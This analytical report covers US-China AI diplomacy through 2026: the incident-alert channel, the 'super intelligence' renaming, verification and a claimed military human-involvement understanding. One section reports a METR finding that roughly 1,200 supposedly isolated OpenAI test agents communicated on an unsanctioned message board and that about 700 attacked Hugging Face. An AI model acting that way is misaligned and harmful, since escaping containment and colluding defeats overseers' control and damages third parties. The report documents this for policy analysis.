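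Chinese state media and commentators described the American interest in talks as a sign of fear. Global Times, a party newspaper, wrote on 26 July that Chinese open-source models now matched those of the leading American companies, and that "the United States' panic makes sense". Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, expected the September talks to produce a few "toothless" clauses on risk. He believed Trump wanted a success before the midterm elections and Washington hoped to write global AI rules that would hold other countries back. Asia Times, which collected these views, reported that commentators thought China's new partnerships at the July conference had especially worried Washington.

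That last claim doesn't fit the dates, because Trump and Xi agreed to the talks in May, two months before anyone signed the WAICO agreement. The broader claim about fear is harder to dismiss. On a benchmark where users choose between two models' answers, the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March, according to Stanford figures that Fudan University cites. Bessent nevertheless called the Chinese "substantially behind us". A small lead could make American officials want talks, but so could Mythos, which was an American achievement. Lizzi Lee, also of the Asia Society, thought Mythos had driven at least part of the momentum before the summit. Trump still talked about a contest, saying on 23 July that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win" while confirming that he and Xi would discuss AI again in September.

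### Why Beijing makes these statements

Analysts have offered several explanations for China's emphasis on human control, and more than one can apply to the same speech.

If Chinese leaders are genuinely worried about AI, they should say so at home as well as abroad, react to dangerous events, and accept some burden on their own industry. There is good evidence for the first two. Xi raised loss of control at a party meeting in January, months before he mentioned it to foreign guests. In DigiChina's forum, Lee described how Chinese officials first dismissed Mythos as American hype or a pretext for denying China access, then began to worry that American companies would keep such models to themselves while Chinese telecoms, infrastructure and logistics remained exposed to attack. That fear is real, but it is about other people using AI against China. It gives Beijing a reason to want rules on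 cyberattacks, but it doesn't show that Beijing expects AI to escape human control.

There is less evidence that China has been willing to slow its AI development for the sake of safety. Lu observed in DigiChina's later forum that China still placed only modest requirements on the underlying models and mostly regulated their applications. Xi also continued to support open-source release, despite its risks. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected the speech to lead to stricter testing before release. If such testing delayed a leading Chinese model, the case that China's concern is sincere would be much stronger.

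In Shanghai, Xi offered developing countries money, training and a say in decisions, as a government seeking influence there would. Schaefer saw WAICO as a way to get those countries to adopt Chinese AI technology, though she noted that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations had not been very successful. The pursuit of influence explains the training places and the language of injustice very well. It explains the demand for human control less well, since China would not need to warn about losing control of AI to win over a country that wants cheap models and trained engineers. China had also written that demand into domestic ethics rules in 2021, long before it had an organisation to promote. Lu linked the demand to the pursuit of influence, saying that a country that wants to lead on AI has to show that it takes other countries' worries seriously.

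Chinese statements on AI safety often include a complaint about "national security" because China opposes export controls. Chen thought China "truly cares about" access to technology and the easing of controls. But in May China did not insist on getting chips before it would discuss safety. It agreed to the AI dialogue even though, according to Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, chip controls were "not a major topic" at the summit.

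China's behaviour over Nvidia's H200, an advanced but not top-level AI chip, is further evidence of this. The United States approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none when Fudan University published its analysis in late May. Washington wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Chinese officials also worried about becoming dependent on American technology again. Beijing evidently cares more about ending American power over its chip supply than about any particular shipment, and talk of human control over AI does little to end that power.

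Xi's proposals do not fit the remaining explanation, that China wants to slow down a rival that is ahead. A government with that aim would propose a pause or a limit on the most powerful models, because such rules would bind the leader first. Xi proposed neither, and compared AI to a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability". The timing does not fit either. A country using safety talk to hold back a leader should need it less as it catches up, but Lu saw Chinese leaders treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while their own models lagged, and begin to speak about it seriously as those models approached the frontier.

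## September and October 2026: The Washington summit and what the US would not negotiate

Four months after Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start talks on AI, their officials held a first round in New York. At the Washington summit that followed, the two governments agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Trump refused to slow American AI development or share American technology.

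### A break-in and a call for rules

In July 2026, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. In May, Bessent had worried about criminals and terrorists getting hold of powerful models, but here a developer had failed to contain its own models, which nobody had stolen.

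By mid-September, worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the summit agenda, according to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). On 23 September, the day Xi landed near Washington, two heads of American AI companies addressed the UN Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules, as Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported. Amodei wanted governments to proceed in stages:

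1. Make small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.
2. Build systems that let governments verify each other's commitments.
3. Set up a global system of alerts.

Altman also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He added that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

### The New York talks

Bessent had already proposed something like Amodei's third stage, though only for two countries. On 20 September he and Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. He described this as a means of communication rather than anything like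 a treaty, and said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported earlier in the month that the Americans also planned to raise cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents. They wanted laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. But Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. China had pressed for changes to those controls more consistently than for anything else, and Roytburg described looser chip controls as one of Xi's main requests that week.

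The Biden administration had offered much the same terms at Geneva in 2024, when it was willing to discuss the dangers of AI but not American restrictions. Security and diplomatic officials had led the Geneva delegations, while the negotiators in New York were economic officials who also had to deal with tariffs and critical minerals. A tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth export controls were both due to end on 10 November, so these officials had to divide their attention between AI and trade.

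China did not immediately respond to the alert proposal. Li called the talks "not bad". The official Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), states in a single sentence that the teams discussed AI and gives no further detail about it. Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI. They had already held one in Geneva, so Beijing was apparently counting the talks with the Trump administration as a new series.

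### Xi and Trump at the White House

After appealing for human control of AI at the arrival ceremony on 24 September, Xi told Trump in their talks that the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua. He also proposed that they exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and work together against its misuse and abuse. That last proposal was close to Bessent's aims. The remark about guarding against each other was harder for Washington to accept, because its restrictions on chip sales are a way of guarding against China.

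Roytburg noticed that Xi's line about human control closely matched what speakers had told the Security Council the day before. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel, wanted AI that "demonstrably remains under our control", and Pakistan's foreign minister wanted to "retain human judgment and control". Chinese ethics rules had used the phrase in 2021, so Xi did not need to borrow it. Unlike Xi's sentence, Bengio's "demonstrably" would require someone to prove that people are in control.

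In his post that morning about leaving "super intelligence" exactly where it was, Trump had claimed that China's position was the same. Xi had called for laws, monitoring and early warning in his July speech, which is strong evidence against that claim.

Trump and Xi may have discussed AI only briefly. "We didn't spend that much time talking about it," Trump told reporters on 26 September, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He indicated that they had mostly talked about his new name for the technology. The Chinese readout, in which Trump tells Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity", suggests a more serious discussion. Both accounts could be accurate if Trump said this to Xi in passing, but together they make a detailed discussion of how people would keep control of AI unlikely.

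### The two outcome texts

The White House published its fact sheet on the visit late on 25 September, and China published a list of eight "deliverables and understandings" the next day. The table compares the passages on AI in the two documents. The American wording comes from the quotation in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

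| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
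| Incidents | An agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | An agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two governments' passages on AI match almost word for word apart from the name of the technology. The most likely explanation is that officials agreed on one text and each government then inserted its own term. This makes the AI passage much better evidence of an agreement than the two accounts of the Geneva talks. But these are only announcements, and neither government signed anything binding.

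The American and Chinese versions differ slightly on dates. Read strictly, the American version allowed a meeting before November, while the Chinese version set it for November. Both called it the "next" exchange, which confirms that both governments counted New York as the first.

Human control appears in neither passage, although Xi had raised it twice on 24 September. The Chinese government reported his words in its accounts of the visit but left them out of its list of what the two sides had agreed. Either the Americans would not accept the phrase or the Chinese did not press for it. At Lima in 2024, both governments had reported an agreement on human control, but only over nuclear weapons.

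The AI passage is also vaguer than the trade items around it. The two sides agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to The Manila Times' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The only verifiable detail in the AI passage is the month of the next meeting. The passage comes seventh on the Chinese list, between drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas to a zoo in Atlanta.

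CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* judged that the summit had produced no major breakthrough, but cited analysts who valued the summit's working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. China sounded more enthusiastic two days after publishing its list, when it called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

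### What the incident channel leaves open

Bessent had proposed notifications only for incidents that amounted to national security events. The published texts drop that threshold and refer only to "incidents". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

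The Hugging Face break-in shows why the definition of "incident" matters. American agents attacked a platform used by developers around the world, without any government ordering it. The agreed wording does not settle whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing within hours, in case the agents went on to Chinese targets, or whether the attack was a matter between two companies. It also does not require companies to report such events to their own governments, so a government may have no warning to pass on.

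Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, and the comparison is useful up to a point. If agents running on American servers started attacking Chinese power stations, Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered the attack, and a quick denial from Washington could stop them from retaliating. But they would have to believe the denial, and a government that had ordered such an attack would also have reason to deny it.

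A government that honestly reports an incident also reveals something about what its companies' models can do and where their defences failed. Both sides will therefore be tempted to report late or not at all, and the texts provide no way to detect that. This weakness is tolerable in a warning system, which a single useful message could justify, but it would be much more serious in an agreement to limit AI, where one hidden violation could defeat the purpose.

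The channel is also separate from the military one. In an addition to its eight points, China recorded that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither government has explained which channel officials should use if an AI system in a weapon goes wrong.

### Super intelligence, or AI

The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", or "SI". Some news reports repeated this as fact. For instance, the summary of *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) states that Trump and Xi "agreed to call AI super intelligence".

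The Chinese government, however, did not adopt the new name. Trump had said that Xi seemed to like it, and on 26 September the foreign ministry replied that China "respects" the American change and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Neither verb commits China to using the term. The ministry's statement referred to "artificial intelligence technologies" and suggested that all parties could hold discussions and "seek consensus", which implies that they had not yet agreed. China's list of outcomes, published the same day, uses only "AI", as does Xinhua's report of Wang Yi's remarks four weeks later. Xi may still have said something polite about the name in private.

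The name spread quickly within the US government. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its members include Vance and Bessent, so the official who had proposed the incident channel is also part of it.

The new name, "super intelligence", covers both ordinary chatbots and machines far more capable than people, which makes it harder to tell what Washington is refusing to negotiate. An official who refuses limits on "super intelligence" may not have considered the more capable machines at all.

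The same confusion could affect a concession to limit only the most powerful systems, because the American side could no longer call them "superintelligence" without seeming to mean all AI. The drafters would have to define the systems another way, perhaps by what a model can do or how much computing power it took to train. Such a definition would be better anyway, but neither government has proposed one to the other.

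### What Washington will not negotiate

The US refusal to negotiate over superintelligence is inferred from several statements, mostly by Trump, as no American official appears to have stated it explicitly. At the UN on 22 September, Trump rejected international control of AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted no change and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). That suggests prosecuting people who break existing laws, rather than setting conditions before a company builds or releases a model.

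He was most explicit on 26 September, when he told reporters as he left the White House that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He said the people who wanted brakes were trying "to stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". He said of cooperation with China, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

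He made these remarks a day after his administration announced a dialogue and a warning channel with China. Separating four kinds of cooperation makes the remarks easier to reconcile with the announcement.

| Kind of cooperation | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about risks | Agreed | Agreed |
| Warning of incidents | Proposed it | Agreed six days later |
| Limiting development | Refused | Has asked for human control and common rules, but not for a pause or a cap |
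| Sharing technology | Refused, and kept chip controls out of the talks | Wants the two countries to combine their strengths and wants looser chip controls |

Trump's comments treated the last two as the same thing. His point about not opening up when ahead is a reason to keep models, chips and research secret, but not a reason to refuse limits, because two governments could each require safety tests before release without showing each other any code. Sharing technology could speed up AI development, so a person worried about AI could support limits and oppose sharing, which is roughly the reverse of what Xi asked for.

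In October, Wang Yi also linked managing AI's risks to cooperating on it. He told his American visitors that the two countries should "not only guard against risks but also engage in cooperation", so that AI would promote common prosperity as well as security, according to Xinhua. Beijing therefore regards a dialogue limited to dangers, which is nearly all Washington wants, as incomplete.

Information about threats is a borderline case. The Americans had planned to ask laboratories on both sides to share it, but a good warning about a dangerous model may reveal how the model works. The boundary became even less clear on 2 October, when The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down such work despite the progress at the summit. The dialogue and the channel could continue as planned if he meant only joint research or joint rules,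 but refusing all cooperation on safety would contradict what his officials had just agreed to.

Trump's objection to limits on AI extends beyond China. At a gathering of AI executives and officials in late September, he stressed self-regulation over government rules, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), and leaders of six large American technology companies signed a voluntary accord. Since he does not want binding limits at home, he is unlikely to accept them in a treaty. By 20 November, however, he was talking about "joint guardrails" with Xi, according to jacquesthibs' blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

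### Whether the leader loses by slowing down

Trump argues against slowing AI development because the United States could lose its lead. If it slowed down for safety and China didn't, China would catch up, and the United States would have less influence over a technology that would still exist. This is hard to rebut as an argument against the United States pausing alone.

Trump's argument works against a unilateral pause and a long-lasting cap on capabilities, but not against a temporary halt that both countries observe. Suppose American models are eight months ahead. If only American companies stop for six months, the lead shrinks to two months. If companies in both countries stop for six months and nobody cheats, the lead stays at eight months. If the governments agree to cap capabilities at today's American level, Chinese companies reach the cap after eight months, and the lead disappears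 for as long as the cap lasts.

If the United States really leads "by a lot", it can spend a few months on testing and still be ahead. If the lead is small, as some benchmark results from earlier in 2026 suggest, a delay would hurt the United States more. But Chinese models would then soon be about as dangerous as American ones, which strengthens the case for common rules. The Carnegie Endowment made a related argument in May for putting AI on the Beijing agenda. It said that Chinese models would probably soon match the hacking abilities of American models such as Mythos, and that a model built in either country could cause catastrophic harm anywhere.

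Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that the administration can dismiss any slowdown as strategically dangerous because it treats American technological primacy as a national security imperative. If officials define security as being ahead, no evidence that AI itself is dangerous can count in favour of going slower. This is a fair criticism of Trump's September remarks, in which he weighed the danger from China but gave almost no weight to danger from AI. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* feared that the race could drive all of humanity "off a cliff", in which case winning it would not protect the winning country.

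Trump compared this possibility to global warming and to the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia. He called these hoaxes and said that, by the same logic, "You're all supposed to be dead now." This is a poor argument because global warming is real, and even a false alarm about one subject would be no evidence about another. His administration acted more cautiously than he spoke. It proposed a hotline for AI risks, which it would have had no reason to do if it believed they were a hoax.

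A better reply for him would be that nobody has shown that a pause of a few months would make AI safer, and that a halt without a research plan might only postpone the danger. American AI companies also disagree among themselves. Altman's willingness to slow down again weakens the claim that competition makes slowing impossible, but he made that promise only for his own company. The administration also wants AI to drive economic growth. Trump's AI advisers have included the investor David Sacks and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips and whose sales a slowdown would hurt.

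### Whether China's promises could be verified

A joint halt would preserve the American lead only if China kept its word, and the second part of the American case is doubt that it would. Trump did not raise this doubt in his remarks on 26 September, but it is common among American specialists. *MAD problem*, an article from May 2026, reported that American AI researchers doubted the sincerity of Chinese officials and that Chinese laboratories had been comparatively lax about safety. The documents accompanying DeepSeek's V4 model left out safeguards common in American laboratories. The article quoted Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, as saying that China's stated concerns were performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad".

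The laxity is a stronger point than the guess about motives. A government can be sincere and still do little, and the article suggests innocent reasons for this. Chinese models may not yet have been powerful enough to pose the gravest threats, or the laboratories may have lacked the time and money for tests. In any case, arms control has never depended on sincerity, since governments verify agreements because they do not trust each other.

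*MAD problem* describes two ways that governments might monitor AI. They could allow inspections, or they could send information on the activity of their data centres to an international umpire, modelled on the UN agency that monitors nuclear material. Both were "a long way off", and both would miss a good deal. A monitor that watched for large training runs might notice a secret project to build a more powerful model, but it would not have noticed OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, because that happened during tests of existing models.

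So Washington has good reason not to sign a limit on AI development now, but that doesn't justify refusing to negotiate one, because the two countries can only get inspections through negotiation. Amodei's stages put verification before the global alert system, perhaps for this reason. The two governments instead began with alerts, which need no verification, and left the harder problem of verification unsolved. The Trump administration has treated verification as possible elsewhere. Its 2025 action plan proposed checking the location of advanced chips, and Trump offered the UN an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons.

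In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) had argued for a deal in terms that Trump might like. They accepted that both countries had logical reasons to compete and to seek control of the AI supply chain. But they argued that unchecked escalation by either would endanger global security, and that a deal with China could define Trump's legacy. Their argument requires Americans to believe that an uncontrolled race is riskier than an imperfect agreement, but not to trust China. In September, Trump and his critics still disagreed strongly about which was riskier.

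### The suspicion that safety means containment

Beijing, in turn, suspects that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back, though no Chinese official seems to have said this publicly about the September talks. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, came closest at the Security Council when it warned governments against letting safety measures become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as an attack on American chip controls, or on rules that would favour a few leading models over open-source ones. The warning resembles Xi's July complaint about overstretching national security, but Pakistan has its own reasons to want cheap technology, so its words are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think. Chen Xia's prediction that Washington would try to write rules that held other countries back is more direct, though he is a columnist rather than an official.

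The suspicion is plausible. Amodei and Altman, who both run companies that sell closed models, want a regime with extensive testing, verification and a coordinated pace. Roytburg observed that a few well-funded companies could meet those requirements most easily. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when his team tried to use closed American models against the attack in July, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open-source Chinese model instead. He considered the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. His account suggests that restricted models are not always safer, although attackers can download an open model as easily as defenders can.

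Washington's September proposal does not fit well with Chinese suspicions of containment. A warning channel places no burden on Chinese companies, and China accepted it without any concession on chips. The administration also refused any limits on AI development, so it cannot use such limits to contain China. The chip controls do hold China back, but they are openly restrictive, and American officials kept them out of the safety talks. Chinese fears of containment therefore apply better to the AI companies' proposals, or to what a future American government might do with them.

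Trump thinks limits on AI would help China, while Chen thinks American rules would help the United States. Both could be right, because they have different limits in mind. A long-lasting ceiling helps the country that is behind, while a halt that freezes the present gap helps the country that is ahead. A negotiator would need to find a limit between these, perhaps a halt triggered by specific test results in either country, and persuade each government that it did not favour the other.

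## November and December 2026: The Shenzhen meeting and human involvement in military decisions

Six weeks after Trump said that the United States would not put on brakes, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, began to describe American aims in words close to Xi's. On 10 November Bessent spoke of keeping "human judgment" in command of AI, and on 20 November he said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in major military decisions. Neither Chinese account of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen mentions such an agreement, and Trump again rejected global AI rules on the same trip.

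### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations a week before travelling to China. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report on his prepared remarks, he expected the new AI dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also mentioned the direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

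The phrase about human judgment is very close to China's wording. In July Xi had asked countries to keep AI 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control". Both men were talking about AI in general, whereas Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment only over the use of force, and only at "appropriate levels". "Firmly in command" also sounds stricter than "appropriate".

The two men differed more over how to achieve this. Xi wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Bessent offered to compare practices, which neither government would have to adopt. But Bessent was more specific about testing, because Xi's July list does not include testing models before release.

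Neither government's September texts on AI mentioned human control, so its appearance on an American agenda was a change. China may not have accepted that agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither pre-release checks nor human authority over consequential decisions. Beijing would have little reason to refuse to discuss human authority over such decisions, having raised the topic for years. Pre-release testing could be more awkward if Chinese officials thought the Americans wanted to learn about Chinese models.

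Bessent set modest expectations for the talks, saying the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences because their interests and approaches would not always align. He added that the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced. That second point leaves room for more cooperation than Trump had seemed willing to consider in September.

### What Xi and Trump said in Shenzhen

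The leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Speaking to business executives on the first day, Xi asked the region's economies to coordinate more closely on AI and the digital economy, Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*. Xi also praised the emergence of many large AI models and the spread of new technology to households.

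Trump told the forum in November that he would block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). He did not want to "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". But he also accepted that AI had some dangers, after comparing warnings about it to hoaxes in September. He called it "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and said "we have to be careful".

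The two presidents then met for about an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). In the fuller Chinese account, the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi tells Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control".

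At the White House in September, Xi had mentioned developing AI before he mentioned controlling it, and had ended with benefits to the public. The Shenzhen sentence is only about risk and control, so it is a plainer appeal for safety. But it contains no test or deadline, and it comes last in Xi's remarks, after drugs, illegal immigration and telephone fraud.

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry's account also has Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", but describes no agreed safety mechanism. Chinese officials thus used Trump's new name for AI when they reported his words and "AI" when they reported Xi's, whereas their September readout used "AI" for both men. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes no remarks by Trump about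 AI. It reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for their relationship of strategic stability, but doesn't connect the plan to AI.

American accounts of what the presidents said to each other about AI come mainly from interviews. The White House's *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026) promotes an interview Trump gave Fox News from Shenzhen. The interview took place on the evening of 18 November, US time, before the afternoon meeting in China, so it can't describe that meeting.

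### Where "minimum guardrails" came from

Some coverage of the summit reported that Trump and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to an interview Trump gave NBC on 19 November. Trump said he and Xi shared a strong interest in the subject, and that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails". He also said they "didn't get into the definition".

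Even the word "minimum" may not be exact, because BigGo Finance's quotations seem to have been translated into another language and then back into English. According to Ng, Trump spoke of China's "insatiable appetite" for farm goods and of a "very lopsided relationship". In BigGo Finance's version of the same remarks, China has "limitless demand" and the relationship was "very unbalanced". A blog post quoted Trump as saying "joint guardrails", which would suggest rules that the two governments share.

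Trump also uses the word "guardrail" loosely. In September he called the Justice Department "our guardrail", and if he meant something similar in November, each country could already have its minimum guardrails. The Chinese accounts of the meeting do not mention guardrails. The phrase is therefore good evidence that Trump was willing to discuss some limits, but poor evidence of an agreement.

### Bessent's account of the military understanding

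Bessent gave a more definite account on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip. The quotations are from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

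He said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But he argued that this competition was separate from the understanding that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and would not affect it. The distinction is sensible, because two armed rivals can both want to avoid a war that neither government chose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

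Neither Chinese account of the meeting confirms what Bessent said. Xi's sentence about keeping AI under human control implicitly covers military AI, and China demanded human control of weapon systems in its 2021 position paper. Beijing would therefore have had no obvious reason to reject the idea in Shenzhen. But Xi's general demand does not show that he reached a military agreement with Trump.

China's silence is not a denial. After the Lima meeting in 2024, only the American readout included a sentence on developing military AI prudently and responsibly. Nearly two years later, in October 2026, *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a CCTV News programme on Chinese state television, listed that point among those both presidents had confirmed at Lima. Chinese media may later do the same for the Shenzhen meeting.

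Trump's remarks are a stronger reason for caution. If he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" of guardrails, they probably didn't settle which military decisions need a human. Most likely, one of them said people should stay involved in military decisions, the other agreed, and Bessent supplied the detail. Bessent's phrase "when it says that both sides agree" might refer to a written text, but people often speak that loosely on television.

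At Lima, both governments published nearly the same sentence on nuclear weapons. Only the United States has reported the Shenzhen understanding, through its treasury secretary, who doesn't command forces or write weapons policy. American law doesn't explicitly require officials to put an oral understanding in writing, so if this one is only oral, its exact terms may never become public.

### What the phrases would cover

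Bessent's three descriptions of the agreement differ in scope. "Any military decisions" could include choosing a target, moving fuel or jamming a radio. "Major military actions" would leave out small ones, though he did not explain how large an action has to be to count as major. His third description, about launching an operation, covers only the operation's start.

Suppose a commander sends 200 drones into an area for two hours to destroy armoured vehicles, and software picks each vehicle without asking anyone. Under the broadest phrase, a strict reader would treat each choice of target as a decision, so a person would have to take part in every one, and the swarm could not work as designed. A looser reader would say the commander was involved by giving the order.

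An attack by 200 drones is probably "major" under the second phrase, so whether the phrase applies depends on whether the swarm is "autonomous". The broad definition in Directive 3000.09 includes the swarm, but China's narrow 2022 definition excludes it because a person launched it. The two governments could therefore agree to the same wording and still disagree about whether this attack violated it. The third phrase would allow the swarm because a human launched it.

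A missile launch is easier to judge. All three phrases would forbid software from firing missiles at an enemy's bases when sensors detect an attack, before anyone can respond. They would allow the launch if the software only recommended it and an officer with four minutes to decide approved it, even if the attack was a false alarm and the officer had no way to check.

| Case | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | "Launched without a human" |
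|---|---|---|---|
| 200 drones pick their own targets after a commander launches them | Forbidden on a strict reading | Depends on what "autonomous" means | Allowed |
| Two such drones attack a single truck | Forbidden on a strict reading | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Software fires missiles at enemy bases by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An officer approves the software's recommendation to fire them | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
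| A ship's defences automatically shoot down one incoming missile | Allowed only if a supervising operator counts as "involved" | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

"Involved" is a weaker word than "control" or "judgment". A person who watches a screen is involved, and so is one who approves every recommendation without reading it. In the broadest phrase, the AI even makes the decision and the human only takes part.

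A recent case shows how much depends on what the person does. The CCTV News programme retold a September CNN report about American forces on patrol at sea. An intelligence analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and the forces had begun preparing to board the ship. An officer prevented a dangerous mistake by looking at the intelligence more closely and finding that AI had helped to produce it. If nobody had checked and the boarding had gone ahead, it would still have satisfied all of Bessent's phrases, because people were involved throughout.

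Taken literally, the second phrase would still change American policy, because Directive 3000.09 does not forbid using approved autonomous weapons in a major operation. If the agreement exists in that form, the defence department should have to amend the directive or explain why it already complies. China would also have to accept tighter limits than the narrow ban it has proposed. The military memorandum on crisis communication, which the two governments agreed in September to conclude, would be a natural place to record the understanding. Reuters also reported that the agreement requires "other safeguards", without naming any.

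### The declaration with Russia

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three issued a joint declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points cover UN reform, petroleum supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the weapons' spread.

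The declaration doesn't mention AI or repeat the Lima sentence on human control over nuclear weapons. That sentence would have been the obvious addition, since Russia had never made such a commitment. Russia may have objected, or nobody may have proposed it in a text of four short points. Officials could still raise the subject in the new dialogue, because machines that help detect attacks are one source of nuclear risk. But the declaration doesn't set a date or agenda for that dialogue.

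The point on UN reform could also matter for AI. The leaders want a UN that responds better to "global challenges" and keeps to its "fundamental mission" of peace and security. China could cite "global challenges" to support a larger UN role in AI, while the United States could cite the "fundamental mission" to oppose one.

### The November chip rule

On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, as AsiaOne reported.

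The rule indicates that Washington has kept adding controls despite accepting "strategic stability". Analysts had wondered at the time of the Beijing summit in May whether it would stop. Bessent defended the new measures on 20 November, saying that "the remote access has been curtailed". Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, though he said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

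A Chinese company can support Chinese chipmakers by refusing to import H200s and still train its models on better American chips rented abroad. Washington may have done more to slow Chinese AI by blocking these rentals than by limiting sales of the H200, which China was hesitant to buy.

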